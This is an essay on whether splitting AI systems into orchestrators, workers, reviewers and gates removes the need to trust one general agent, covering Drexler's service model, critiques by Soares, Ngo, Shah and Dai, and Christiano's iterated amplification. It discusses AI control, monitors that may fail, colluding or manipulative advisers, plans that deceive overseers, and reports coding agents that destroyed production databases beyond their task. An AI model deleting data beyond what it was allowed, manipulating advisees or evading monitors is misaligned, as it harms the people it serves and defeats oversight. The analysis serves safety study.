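# Does splitting an AI system into parts remove the need for one trusted general agent?

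## What a decomposed AI system is, and what it means for trust to land somewhere

A decomposed AI system consists of several parts with separate roles, none of which does the whole task alone. One part may plan, others carry out pieces of the plan, others check the work, and a person may approve the result. Designers split systems up for engineering reasons such as speed and accuracy. Some researchers also see a route to safety, because a set of narrow parts might do the work of a single general agent without anyone having to trust a machine with broad judgement. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) summarises Eric Drexler's version, in which one service supplies a model of the world, another plans and a third decides. Such a design may remove the part that needs trusting, or it may only make that part smaller or put it somewhere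 less visible.

An AI agent is an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. This is close to the definition Casper and Mindermann (2026) give in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including code and commands to other software. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, while in an agent the model chooses the steps and tools. The guide warns that people who use an agent "must have some level of trust in its decision-making".

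A single agent can do all of this with one model, a memory and some tools. A multi-agent system has several such agents that coordinate, communicate or compete. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) points out that such a system also needs mechanisms for passing messages, dividing roles and settling conflicts. Whoever relies on the system must be able to rely on these mechanisms too.

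Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Casper and Mindermann say that current work mostly concerns behaviour, which is the part anyone can observe. A misaligned model may be very capable and still pursue something its owners never wanted. A system's alignment burden is the good judgement and good intent that some part of it must supply because nothing else would catch that part's failure. A single general agent with free access to everything carries the whole burden.

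### One task, followed through the parts

Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its customer database to a new supplier.

The request goes first to the orchestrator, which splits the task, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. Some papers call it a manager or coordinator. Anthropic recommends this pattern for jobs whose subtasks nobody can list in advance. A database migration is a fair example, since the work depends on what turns up in the old system. The orchestrator draws up a plan: inventory the old database, write a script that copies the records into the new supplier's format, write a second script that compares the copy with the original, point the company's website at the new database, and delete the old one.

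Each piece of the task goes to a worker, the part of the system that carries it out. A worker is usually a language model as well, often the same model as the orchestrator with different instructions and fewer files. For example, the instructions and files given to the worker that writes the copying script may not mention that the company has a website.

A reviewer reads each script before it runs and either approves it or returns it with comments. The reviewer is a kind of monitor, a model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags, blocks or escalates them. Other monitors watch the work as it happens.

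A gate sits between the workers and the two databases. In this example it is ordinary code with a short list of rules (security engineers call the strictest form of such a gate a reference monitor). Workers may read the old database and write to the new one, but they may not delete anything from the old one until a person has signed off. The gate applies these rules without any information about what a customer is or why the company wants to move.

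Finally, the orchestrator sends an employee a report with record counts, test results and a request for approval. The employee approves, the gate permits the deletion, and the system deletes the old database.

### Finding the parts that carry the burden

In computer security, a system's trusted computing base is the set of all parts whose failure would break the system's guarantees. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary, covers the "totality of protection mechanisms" that together enforce a security policy. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, instead includes anything that would undermine the system's security if an attacker took it over. This second definition works better for decomposed AI because it can include an orchestrator, which is not a protection mechanism but could ruin the company with a bad enough plan.

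Trust lands on a part if its failure alone can cause the harm. We call such a part trusted because the design relies on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance.

Suppose the harm is permanent loss of customer records, and only one part fails at a time. If a worker writes a copying script that skips a third of the records, the reviewer catches it, so the worker's failure alone doesn't cause the harm. If the employee approves the deletion before the copy has finished, the gate follows its rules and allows it, and the records are lost. The employee is therefore a trusted part. The orchestrator is also a trusted part if the employee sees only its report, because a false statement that the copy is complete would lead a careful employee to approve the deletion.

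The reviewer is a harder case. Its lapses do no damage as long as the workers write sound scripts, so it looks harmless on a strict reading of "alone". Much depends on what the designer assumes about the other parts. AI control is the practice of designing for safety on the assumption that a capable model may be misaligned. Its methods, such as monitoring, restricted permissions and human review, aim to prevent serious harm even if the model actively works against them.

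Once the designer assumes that a worker may be hostile, a bad script has to be expected. If no later check would notice missing records, a single lapse by the reviewer is enough for such a script to remove records undetected. The assumption therefore shifts the burden of trust to the reviewer, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

In *Safety Cases*, a framework for arguing that an AI deployment is safe, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) turn this into a procedure. The developer divides the deployment into subsystems and asks first which could cause an unacceptable outcome unilaterally, and then which outcomes would take several subsystems acting together. One of their subsystems is an agent with a watchdog model that filters its actions. For that pair, the developer estimates how likely each combination of well-behaved and badly behaved models is, then works through the combinations,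 assuming each time that the bad models follow the best strategy open to them. Clymer and colleagues say the estimates must rest on arguments that particular models are trustworthy, so even a control argument of this kind relies on some trust.

An accident in April 2026 shows how the test works on a real system. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had guessed where it should have checked. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane, who was using the agent at PocketOS, placed more of the blame on the systems around it. A single call to the cloud host's interface could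 erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens were so broad that an agent working in a test environment could reach the live one.

Every part except the agent worked as built, and the data was still lost. That makes the agent a trusted part, whatever anyone at PocketOS would have called it beforehand. For this harm, a confirmation step would have shifted that trust from the agent to whoever answered the confirmation. Backups the agent couldn't reach would have been better, because losing the records would then have taken two failures.

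Splitting a system can also lengthen the list. If each of *n* subsystems has an independent probability *p* of causing the harm alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With twenty subsystems at 1% each, that is about 18%. Clymer and colleagues give this formula but reject it for deliberate sabotage, because developers who catch one attempt will react. If they react by shutting everything down, and attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being caught, that is just under 5%, however many subsystems there are. But real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the checks. Reacting to caught attempts also doesn't help with a harm like the PocketOS deletion, where the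 first failure did the damage.

### Intent, competence, authority and range

Knowing which part must be trusted doesn't tell us what would make it trustworthy. Most discussion of alignment focuses on one requirement, good intent. An orchestrator that wanted to keep a hidden copy of the customer records could write that into the plan, and making it more skilled would not make it safer.

Competence, which here means the ability to judge the whole task, is a separate need. Every script in the migration may be correct even though the migration itself is a mistake, for example because the new supplier stores its data in a country where the company's contracts forbid it. A reviewer that sees one script at a time cannot notice this, even if it is well-intentioned. Anthropic similarly says of coding agents that automated tests help to verify that code functions, but human review "remains crucial"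 for checking that it fits the wider requirements of the system. Clymer and colleagues also separate the two needs. They want evidence that an AI adviser can judge at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and further evidence that it will consistently give those judgements, before anyone defers to it on safety.

The third need is authority to stop the task. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which the engineer Alexey Grigorev published as alexeyondata, describes how his AI agent ran a command that wiped a course platform's infrastructure and database while he was moving a separate website to Amazon's cloud. He had chosen to let the two sites share infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the agent had advised against this. The agent's advice was good, but it had no power to insist on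 it. Its competence was uneven, though, since it then ran the destructive command itself. Grigorev eventually restored the database.

By contrast, the gate in the company's migration can refuse any deletion but cannot tell a finished copy from half of one. Casper and Mindermann treat authority as something designers must build in deliberately. The practices they list include approval gates for irreversible actions and off-switches that the agent cannot tamper with, whether for a task, a session or a whole system.

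A fourth measure is how wide a range of situations the part must judge well. The gate only has to decide whether a command deletes something from the old database, so engineers can test it almost exhaustively. The reviewer must judge any script that a worker might write, and the orchestrator must handle whatever the old system contains.

The width of a part's job matters because tests cover only some of the situations it may meet. Clymer and colleagues name two ways a model that passed its tests can fail in use. Conditions may differ from those of the evaluation, which they call distribution shift, or a rare input that the evaluators never sampled may trigger catastrophic behaviour. Grigorev's accident looks like a simple case of distribution shift. According to Fortune (2026), the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish real resources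 from those that were safe to delete. A part with a narrow job can still meet unusual situations, but fewer kinds of them affect its work.

### Removed, shrunk or relocated

The natural comparison for any decomposed design is one general agent that does the same job and is relied on for intent, competence and authority across the whole task. Decomposition can then have three results.

Splitting a system may remove the burden of trust. To show this, someone would have to consider each part in turn, including the people and the written rules, and find that the harm never follows even if that part fails in the worst way while the untrusted parts also behave as badly as possible. This standard is demanding, but a design can sometimes meet it for a single harm. If the company keeps a second backup that no part of the system can reach, the records survive any single failure. But that backup doesn't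 prevent a leak, and may make one slightly more likely. A claim that a design has removed the burden is therefore of little use unless it specifies the harm.

The burden may instead shrink. Some part still needs trust, but it faces a narrower range of situations, needs fewer of the three qualities, or is simple enough to check thoroughly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a design called *Trinity* that aims for this. Its trusted base consists of a parser, a policy engine, a checker for information flows, the adapters that connect to tools, and a log, all written without language models. Even if an attacker completely controls the planner, privileged actions must still pass the fixed checks. Evidence that the burden has shrunk would show that these checks alone stop the harm in question and still allow useful work.

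The burden may instead move to a different part. The sign of this is a part that looks minor in the design, but whose failure would be enough to make the system unsafe, and which must make a judgement about as broad as the single agent's. A monitor that must decide whether an arbitrary plan is acceptable is an obvious candidate, and Casper and Mindermann list the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap.

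Published designs differ on whether the language model belongs in the trusted base. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) holds that agent systems build their trusted base on language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt and which nobody can prove will always enforce a policy. Dehghantanha puts the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its standing instructions inside the base, but treats the code it writes as untrusted. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places language models outside the base, but acknowledges that some policy decisions, such as whether a file contains sensitive data, may depend on probabilistic classifiers that are also outside it.

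Under the failure test, those classifiers can be trusted parts, wherever the diagram places them. Suppose the company forbids sending customer data to outside services, and a classifier wrongly labels a file of customer addresses as harmless test data. The gate follows its rules and lets the file through, so preventing this harm depends on trusting the classifier. *AgentKernel* (2026) acknowledges this more openly by counting its language-model checkers as part of the trusted base. It also says that nobody has yet measured how well they withstand attack in this role, and asks whether fixed checks could replace one of them.

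The lists also include people and their rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats every model output and every message between agents as data that can never authorise anything. It trusts, among other things, a signed policy file and an approval service. The signature protects the policy from tampering but doesn't help if the policy was wrong when somebody signed it. *AgentKernel* leaves open the question "Who writes an agent's capability boundary?" *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with restricted permissions, counts the human operator as part of the trusted computing base when the system accepts an approval. By that definition, the employee in the migration who reads the orchestrator's report and decides whether to press the button is part of the trusted computing base too.

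## The dispute over whether general intelligence can be divided into services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the most developed case that people can have very capable AI without a trusted general agent. He published it as a report in 2019 and reworked it in 2023 and 2025, as language models changed what the parts would look like. His critics argue that one of the parts would still have to be a general agent. If they are right, splitting up the system helps much less, because that part would probably need at least as much trust as the agent it replaced.

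### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to how most writers on AI risk pictured advanced AI, as an AGI agent. This is a single system with artificial general intelligence (roughly, the ability to do any intellectual task a person can) that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Much of the worry about such an agent comes from instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. In an example Drexler recalls from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

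Drexler accepts the thesis but argues that it covers only goals that reach indefinitely into the future. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. A more intelligent version would translate better but would still gain nothing from acquiring a data centre, because the task is over in a moment. Drexler thinks that practically all useful tasks have similar limits, or that people can impose them.

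Drexler calls a system that does a particular task a service. In a summary of his report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that a service is limited in what it produces, the resources it uses and the time it takes. Drexler uses the name Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, for a collection of services that can together do anything. The collection is comprehensive because one of its services develops new ones for jobs that the existing services can't do.

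Drexler wants "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) to mean the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), and claims that a set of services can provide the same breadth. Some services will be agents, such as a system that drives a car. In his picture, AI development produces these agents, but no agent has to be in charge of the development itself.

Drexler would limit a service's task but not its knowledge. A good translator, for example, may need to know history, psychology and chemistry. He also argues that harder optimisation makes a service safer, because it tends to remove any computing spent on matters outside the task. Shah doubts that this meets the real concern, because a system that keeps learning or planning while in use, or that can write to an external memory, may behave in ways that were never tested during the original optimisation.

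Drexler's other main argument is that specialisation works. Companies do things that no single employee could, by dividing knowledge and labour. He also cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts", small networks that it picked from a pool of thousands. The experts' specialities emerged during training. This is decent evidence that dividing labour works, but weaker evidence that it improves safety. Drexler himself calls the specialities peculiar, and an engineer would have struggled to specify what one of these experts should do and test whether it did it.

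The report uses cancer research to show how the scheme should work on a big problem. Drexler took the example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned that a superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody has to give an AI "cure cancer" as a single task. Biomedical research already consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and treating patients, and the law requires human oversight of some of this work. AI could automate these tasks while people decide the direction of the research.

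He doesn't expect competition to push those people out. He expects machines to take over decisions in missile defence and financial trading, where speed matters. But seconds rarely matter in long-term strategy, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person excellent options.

Drexler makes fairly modest claims about how safe AI services would be. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A world with comprehensive services could easily use them to build an AGI agent, and interacting services might together start to behave like an agent that nobody intended. He leaves the last problem for further study.

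### Four functions

In 2023 Drexler restated the idea as the "open agency" model, where "agency" means an organisation, as in "travel agency". His January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reduces the design to four functions: proposing plans, choosing among them, executing them and overseeing the work. Suppose a health ministry wants a drug for a rare cancer and sets up its AI this way.

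In the first step, several generative models receive the ministry's goal and budget as a prompt and compete to propose plans and criticize each other's. The ministry discards most of this output. Drexler sees a safety advantage in this arrangement, since a model that receives its goal as a prompt has no goal of its own to defend when the ministry changes its mind. A bad plan does no damage if somebody rejects it, so by the failure test an individual proposer is not a trusted part. But the ministry can only choose among the plans it is offered, so choosing won't help if every proposer overlooks the same side effect.

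Human officials then choose, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems and explain the options. The obvious danger is an adviser that manipulates them, and Drexler's 2019 report has a neat answer to it. Let *V* be the value of the result if the officials follow the advice, *V*₀ the value if they don't, and *p* the probability that they do. Developers who train an adviser to get good results are in effect training it to maximise

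*pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀.

The adviser can increase the expected result by finding a better plan, which raises *V*, the result if the officials follow the advice. If *V* is greater than *V*₀, the result if they don't, the adviser can also increase the expected result by being more persuasive, which raises *p*, the chance that they agree. With *V* = 10 and *V*₀ = 4, raising *p* from 50% to 90% lifts the expected result from 7 to 9.4, although the plan is the same. Drexler proposes training the adviser on *V* alone, which removes *p* from the objective, so being more persuasive no longer improves the adviser's score.

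This removes one motive for manipulation but doesn't make the advice correct, because *V* is only somebody's estimate, and a plan with an inflated estimate looks just like a good plan. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding bad options depends on the quality of the options and the assessments. He also expects some developers to build advisers that tell clients what they like to hear, because clients will buy them.

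Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. One might run chemical simulations while another books laboratory time. Decomposition most clearly reduces the need for trust at this stage, as long as somebody enforces the limits. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also meant to do a bounded job, but its tokens gave it much more access than the job required.

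The fourth function is oversight. Other AI systems track budgets, milestones and compliance with the rules, and report to the officials, who can revise the plan. Alignment researchers worry about corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Drexler thinks this arrangement already provides it, because any sensible plan includes ways to change the plan. That seems right about the plan, but the overseers may not notice when a change is needed.

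Drexler concludes that "neither the parts nor the whole" amount to a superintelligent AI, so nobody has to work out how to align one. His argument also requires that the models don't collude against the officials, and much of the essay lists conditions that make collusion difficult.

The four functions divide authority well, because the proposers can't act and the agents that act don't choose the goal, but they divide competence much less. Whoever proposes a drug programme has to understand chemistry, clinical trials and regulation together, and so does any critic looking for its flaws. Drexler makes this point in a note to the 2023 essay: "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles.

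### Soares's dilemma

Soares replied to Drexler in 2022, in a series of short dialogues reviewing alignment plans. In one, an "Imaginary Eric" proposes splitting AI into siloed services, though Soares warns that his imaginary speakers may misrepresent the real people. Soares answers that either the split system will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or one of the silos will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

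Soares bases this on a prediction he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to generalise to many new domains, while whatever alignment its developers trained into it will not generalise nearly as well. He thinks a plan that never says what happens at that point avoids the central problem.

Whether services are "too weak to matter" depends on the job. Soares has in mind a pivotal act, roughly an action drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else's unaligned AI. Services that fall well short of this could still move a company's database or do much of the work of finding a drug. So the first half of the dilemma isn't much of a problem for most of what people now want from decomposed systems, though it becomes more of one as the jobs get bigger.

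The dilemma also assumes that the powerful part of intelligence can't be spread across several components, none of which has it alone. This premise is empirical. Someone could test it by building the best possible system out of narrow parts, giving a single general model the same budget, and comparing them on hard tasks.

Soares's claim that the general intelligence must be inside one silo may be false in a way that doesn't help Drexler. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general intelligence emerges from a network of agents with complementary skills. According to the paper, this depends largely on the cost of having agents work together. Standard communication protocols make it more likely, and high deployment costs would delay it. If the hypothesis is right, general intelligence would still exist, but in a network that nobody trained as a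 whole and that has no single part to align.

The other premise is that a part with enough general intelligence is as hard to align in a limited role as on its own. Drexler and Soares really disagree about this. Drexler thinks of a planning model as receiving a goal, writing a plan and stopping. Soares thinks that a sufficiently capable system will end up with aims that its training didn't intend, and he sees no reason why a limited role would contain them. This premise is also partly empirical, since researchers can watch whether capable models stay within their roles. However, they can only observe existing models, and Soares predicts a sudden change in later ones. Good behaviour so far is some evidence, but he would say he expected it. His post is an overview, and he says it doesn't give the full arguments.

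Soares has another objection, which is easy to confuse with the dilemma. In response to a related proposal by Drexler, a restricted language for siloed components, he argues that systems without silos will "start snowballing" and end the world before people with siloed systems can save it. This claim is about a race between developers. Its truth doesn't depend on how safe the siloed systems are, and it doesn't show how much a company has to trust the parts of its own system.

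### Tasks that do not split

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed the report with Drexler while it was in progress and published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He sums them up as a trade-off in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. This is close to Soares's dilemma, but because the trade-off is a matter of degree, there could be a middle range where both problems are manageable.

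Ngo's first example of a task that can't be split between services is the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time. That impression came from conversations, essays and years of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing.

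Today's systems split such work so that one worker reads the sources and another writes from its notes, but the writer doesn't get whatever the notes leave out. The reviewer in the database migration had the same problem because it saw each script but never the whole job. If a task can't tolerate that loss, some part of the system has to see everything and be competent across the whole task.

Ngo objects to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, an AGI's modules and the interfaces between them, not to the idea that an AGI could have modules. He expects systems that learn their own internal structure to easily outcompete those that meet this requirement, because people don't know what the best structure looks like. Without the requirement, though, "service" loses its meaning. Each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and the combination would be dangerous in all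 the usual ways.

Shah makes the same point from the history of machine learning. In image recognition and language processing, end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole path from input to output, beat systems that engineers had built from separate stages. He expects services to come first and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody can build one.

In the 2019 report, Drexler replies that a general system would have to do thousands of unrelated things, and he asks what it would mean to train it on all of them end to end, what the inputs would be, and what developers would reward. He adds that skills learned in depth elsewhere often make a system more robust. For example, driving data rarely shows children chasing balls into the road, but children chase balls all the time in playgrounds, so a self-driving car would do better with a model of children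 learned outside the driving task.

The question was reasonable in 2019, but much of it has since been resolved by the development of large language models. A single network trained on text, mainly to predict what comes next, learns about roads, playgrounds and many other things. Drexler has since accepted that this significantly weakens his argument that a unitary general system would be too complex to build, although he doesn't consider it decisive.

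Ngo's prediction about interfaces has been less accurate so far. Agents now hand work to each other in ordinary language that people can read, and these systems are still competitive. The interfaces add little overhead because the models on both sides are general enough to read and write them. But if developers train the parts together and reward only the final result, the messages could come to carry meanings that a human reader doesn't see.

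Ngo also objects that something has to combine the services for each new task. He suspects that this overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and very long-running plans, which dividing the system into services was supposed to avoid. He also expects firms to remove people who slow things down, starting with chief executives who can't improve on an AI's advice. Firms might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

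Ngo concedes that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, and that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. But he doubts that the services will stay separate. According to a comment of his that the blogger Scott Alexander later quoted in *Open Thread 208*, Drexler relies on modularity to prevent dangerous agency, whereas Ngo expects unified AGIs that aren't modular.

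### The plan-maker and the plan-executor

In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked why nobody could just connect a few services and get an AGI agent. Shah answered that the long-term aims would have to come from somewhere. He said any long task could be split between a plan-maker, which thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan-executor, which carries out the plan's next step and stops. Each is a service by Shah's definition, and together they are generally intelligent, but he expected the pair to have none of the instrumental subgoals that make an AGI agent dangerous.

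Dai then asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. The one-hour limit restricts how long the plan-maker thinks, but not what it writes. The plan could cure cancer by causing human extinction, and include steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere.

Suppose the plan has 2,000 steps and the executor spends ten minutes on each. Neither service runs for more than an hour at a time, yet together they work towards one goal for about two weeks. Limiting the length of each run doesn't limit this long-term aim, because the aim is in the plan, which outlasts every run. To limit the aim, somebody has to restrict a plan's goals, the resources it may use and when it expires.

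Shah accepted the objection and wrote that the subgoals had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan. He still felt that this was a real difference and an easier problem, though he couldn't say exactly why. He suggested that people could ask for a plan that interprets the request sensibly instead of maximising an outcome, and that they could look at the plan. Dai found these reasons hard to follow and suggested that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly for a crucial point. Shah agreed that the point was crucial and that the arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

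Unlike an agent, the pair still can't adapt if a regulator blocks step 300, because the executor can only fail. Most users would want the system to recover, so they would add a loop that reports the failure to the plan-maker and asks for a new plan. The plan-maker then receives the regulator's objection as an obstacle to a cure. Whether the new plan respects the objection or works around it depends entirely on the plan-maker. The loop makes the pair as persistent as an agent, even though both halves are still services. Drexler's four functions also include revising the plan, but he puts human decision-makers and independent monitors between versions.

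If a system has only a plan-maker and an executor, the plan-maker must be trusted, because the executor will faithfully carry out a terrible plan. If the designer puts a reviewer between them and assumes that the plan-maker may be hostile, the reviewer must be trusted instead, and its job is as broad as the plans themselves. This is still an improvement, because the reviewer has a document to read, which a single opaque agent might never produce. Drexler's more careful version of this point is that a plan has to be readable as instructions by whatever carries it out, so people may be able to read it too and reject it if the explanation is poor. Dai worried that builders in a hurry might drop the readable version and let the machines pass plans directly to each other.

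Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, first thought that Drexler would never let anyone give software a goal as broad as curing cancer. After rereading the report, he decided that Drexler allows services that can plan on that scale, but expects senior human decision-makers to restrict access to them. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations get such services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. McCluskey found the assumption plausible, but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

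### One general model in every role

The 2019 report gives the impression that different services would be different systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years later, argues that the report's great omission was foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The critique's author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, but acknowledges that Drexler may not have meant this.

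In 2023 Drexler looked back at the report and conceded part of the point. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology was translating, summarising, answering medical questions and writing code. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He was also uneasy that language models, which in his view have no goals of their own, can easily play characters with dangerous goals.

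Even so, he thought that the core of his model still held. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions, and generality makes this easy, since a new role may need only a new prompt. He calls such a system a role architecture. Each role has designated inputs and a limited set of actions, and the model filling it normally starts each task without memories of the last one. Little should depend on any single output, so that models are good enough if they usually do roughly what people want, even if they sometimes make serious mistakes. By June 2025, Drexler was writing in *AI Prospects* that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

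Soares predicted that one of the silos would contain a general intelligence. When copies of one general model plan, criticise and execute, every silo contains whatever general intelligence that model has. Drexler first held that no part had to be a general agent, but his later position is that a part can be as general as you like, provided that its role is bounded. So whether intelligence can be divided matters less than it did in 2019, and the dispute now depends almost entirely on whether a bounded role can constrain a general model.

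A role can restrict what the model sees, what it may do and how long it runs. Engineers can enforce these limits with ordinary code outside the model, but the limits don't change what the model is able to do. A program that can only translate will translate whatever it receives, including a sentence that tells it to delete a file. A general model in the translator's role might treat that sentence as an instruction and, if its permissions allow, carry it out. Engineers can learn little about this risk from testing its translations.

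If one model fills every role and training has left it with a bad disposition, the planner, the critic and the worker all have that disposition. A design that relies on the critic to catch the planner then provides less protection than it appears to. But better alignment training for that model also improves every part at once, and Drexler considers further progress in alignment extremely important, even though his design is supposed to work without a breakthrough.

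Parts could again become narrow in the knowledge they contain, not just in the tasks they are given. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for reaching the breadth that people want from AGI by orchestrating specialised modules instead of scaling up general models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler predicts that knowledge will move out of models' parameters and into explicit stores that people can update. A designer could then keep chemistry from a part by blocking it from looking chemistry up, whereas leaving chemistry out of the prompt doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it. For now, these are a proposal and a forecast, and something would still need enough knowledge to coordinate the specialists.

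Dai saw another problem, which might be worse if the services really are specialists. Some of the most important safety services would have to judge how disruptive a new technology will be, or which blind spots people have. Narrow training data won't help much with these questions, so the services that can answer them may need the broadest reasoning and arrive only after simpler services have made dangerous technologies possible. Shah replied that this seemed right, and that he didn't think anyone was arguing against it.

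## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

A system may do harm even if its designers can limit every part to a modest job and give every part good intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed on this in a 2018 exchange, but they disagreed about what else a designer would have to add and whether anyone could add it. In 2026, researchers proved a precise version of the point that Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed on.

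### Iterated amplification

The exchange was about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI on tasks that are too hard for any person to do or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The real results would take about ten years, and one person's snap judgement might be poor. So the person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs more and which serves more people. Several copies of the AI answer these, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. The AI then learns to predict this combined verdict on its own.

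At first the AI answers at random and the person does all the work. The AI soon learns to copy the simplest answers. The person can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the AI learns to answer too. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person's time. If all goes well, the AI eventually approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of that person would say.

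The final product is a single agent. Training doesn't preserve the decomposition, so the agent may learn to solve a problem without splitting it. While Drexler tries to avoid having a general agent, Christiano wants to build one that people can trust out of pieces they already trust. Christiano's approach works only if a team of trustworthy pieces is itself trustworthy, and if an agent that imitates such a team is trustworthy too.

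Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the AI had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after 50 shuffles, the AI can find its position after 25, and then ask where an item in that position goes after another 25. The AI learned all five puzzles almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits the questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a short program, not a person, split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks.

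### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Yudkowsky wrote his objections in March 2018, and MIRI (2018) published them in May with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky warned that he might be misrepresenting the proposal, because he couldn't find one consistent set-up in which all its pieces worked.

Yudkowsky began with a claim he expected Christiano to accept, that some systems of aligned parts behave badly, so nobody can infer that a system is aligned from the alignment of its parts without a further premise. To show why, he used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese, since the person in it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, and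 that this is the problem. If the conversation is about what to order in a restaurant, the person's own taste in food has no effect on the order.

Yudkowsky asked what a large team of small agents would look like in practice, and Christiano described people who each live for a single day, pass around one another's phone numbers, and have no idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands. A kind clerk who passes on a phone number can't refuse to help with a harmful project if the clerk doesn't know the project exists.

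Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't know calculus. If each member of the team started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, he couldn't see how the team would invent the method, except by carrying out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood. Letting members break the rules on grounds of conscience wouldn't help, because they don't understand the method and so can't tell whether the team is using it for good or evil.

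This argument depends heavily on the one-day limit. Christiano wanted the limit because training requires many examples of human work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. Yudkowsky was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do nice things. So he objected only to dividing work so finely that no part understands its purpose.

Most systems that companies build today are less extreme. In the database migration, for example, the orchestrator has the whole plan. Giving one part a view of the whole is the obvious remedy for Yudkowsky's problem, but people must then trust that part to have good intentions and to judge the whole task competently, which is most of what they had to trust the single agent for.

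### X and only X

Yudkowsky's other main objection is that people's tests of what an AI produces can miss side effects. Suppose they ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves and use the score to train the AI. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals, without affecting the score.

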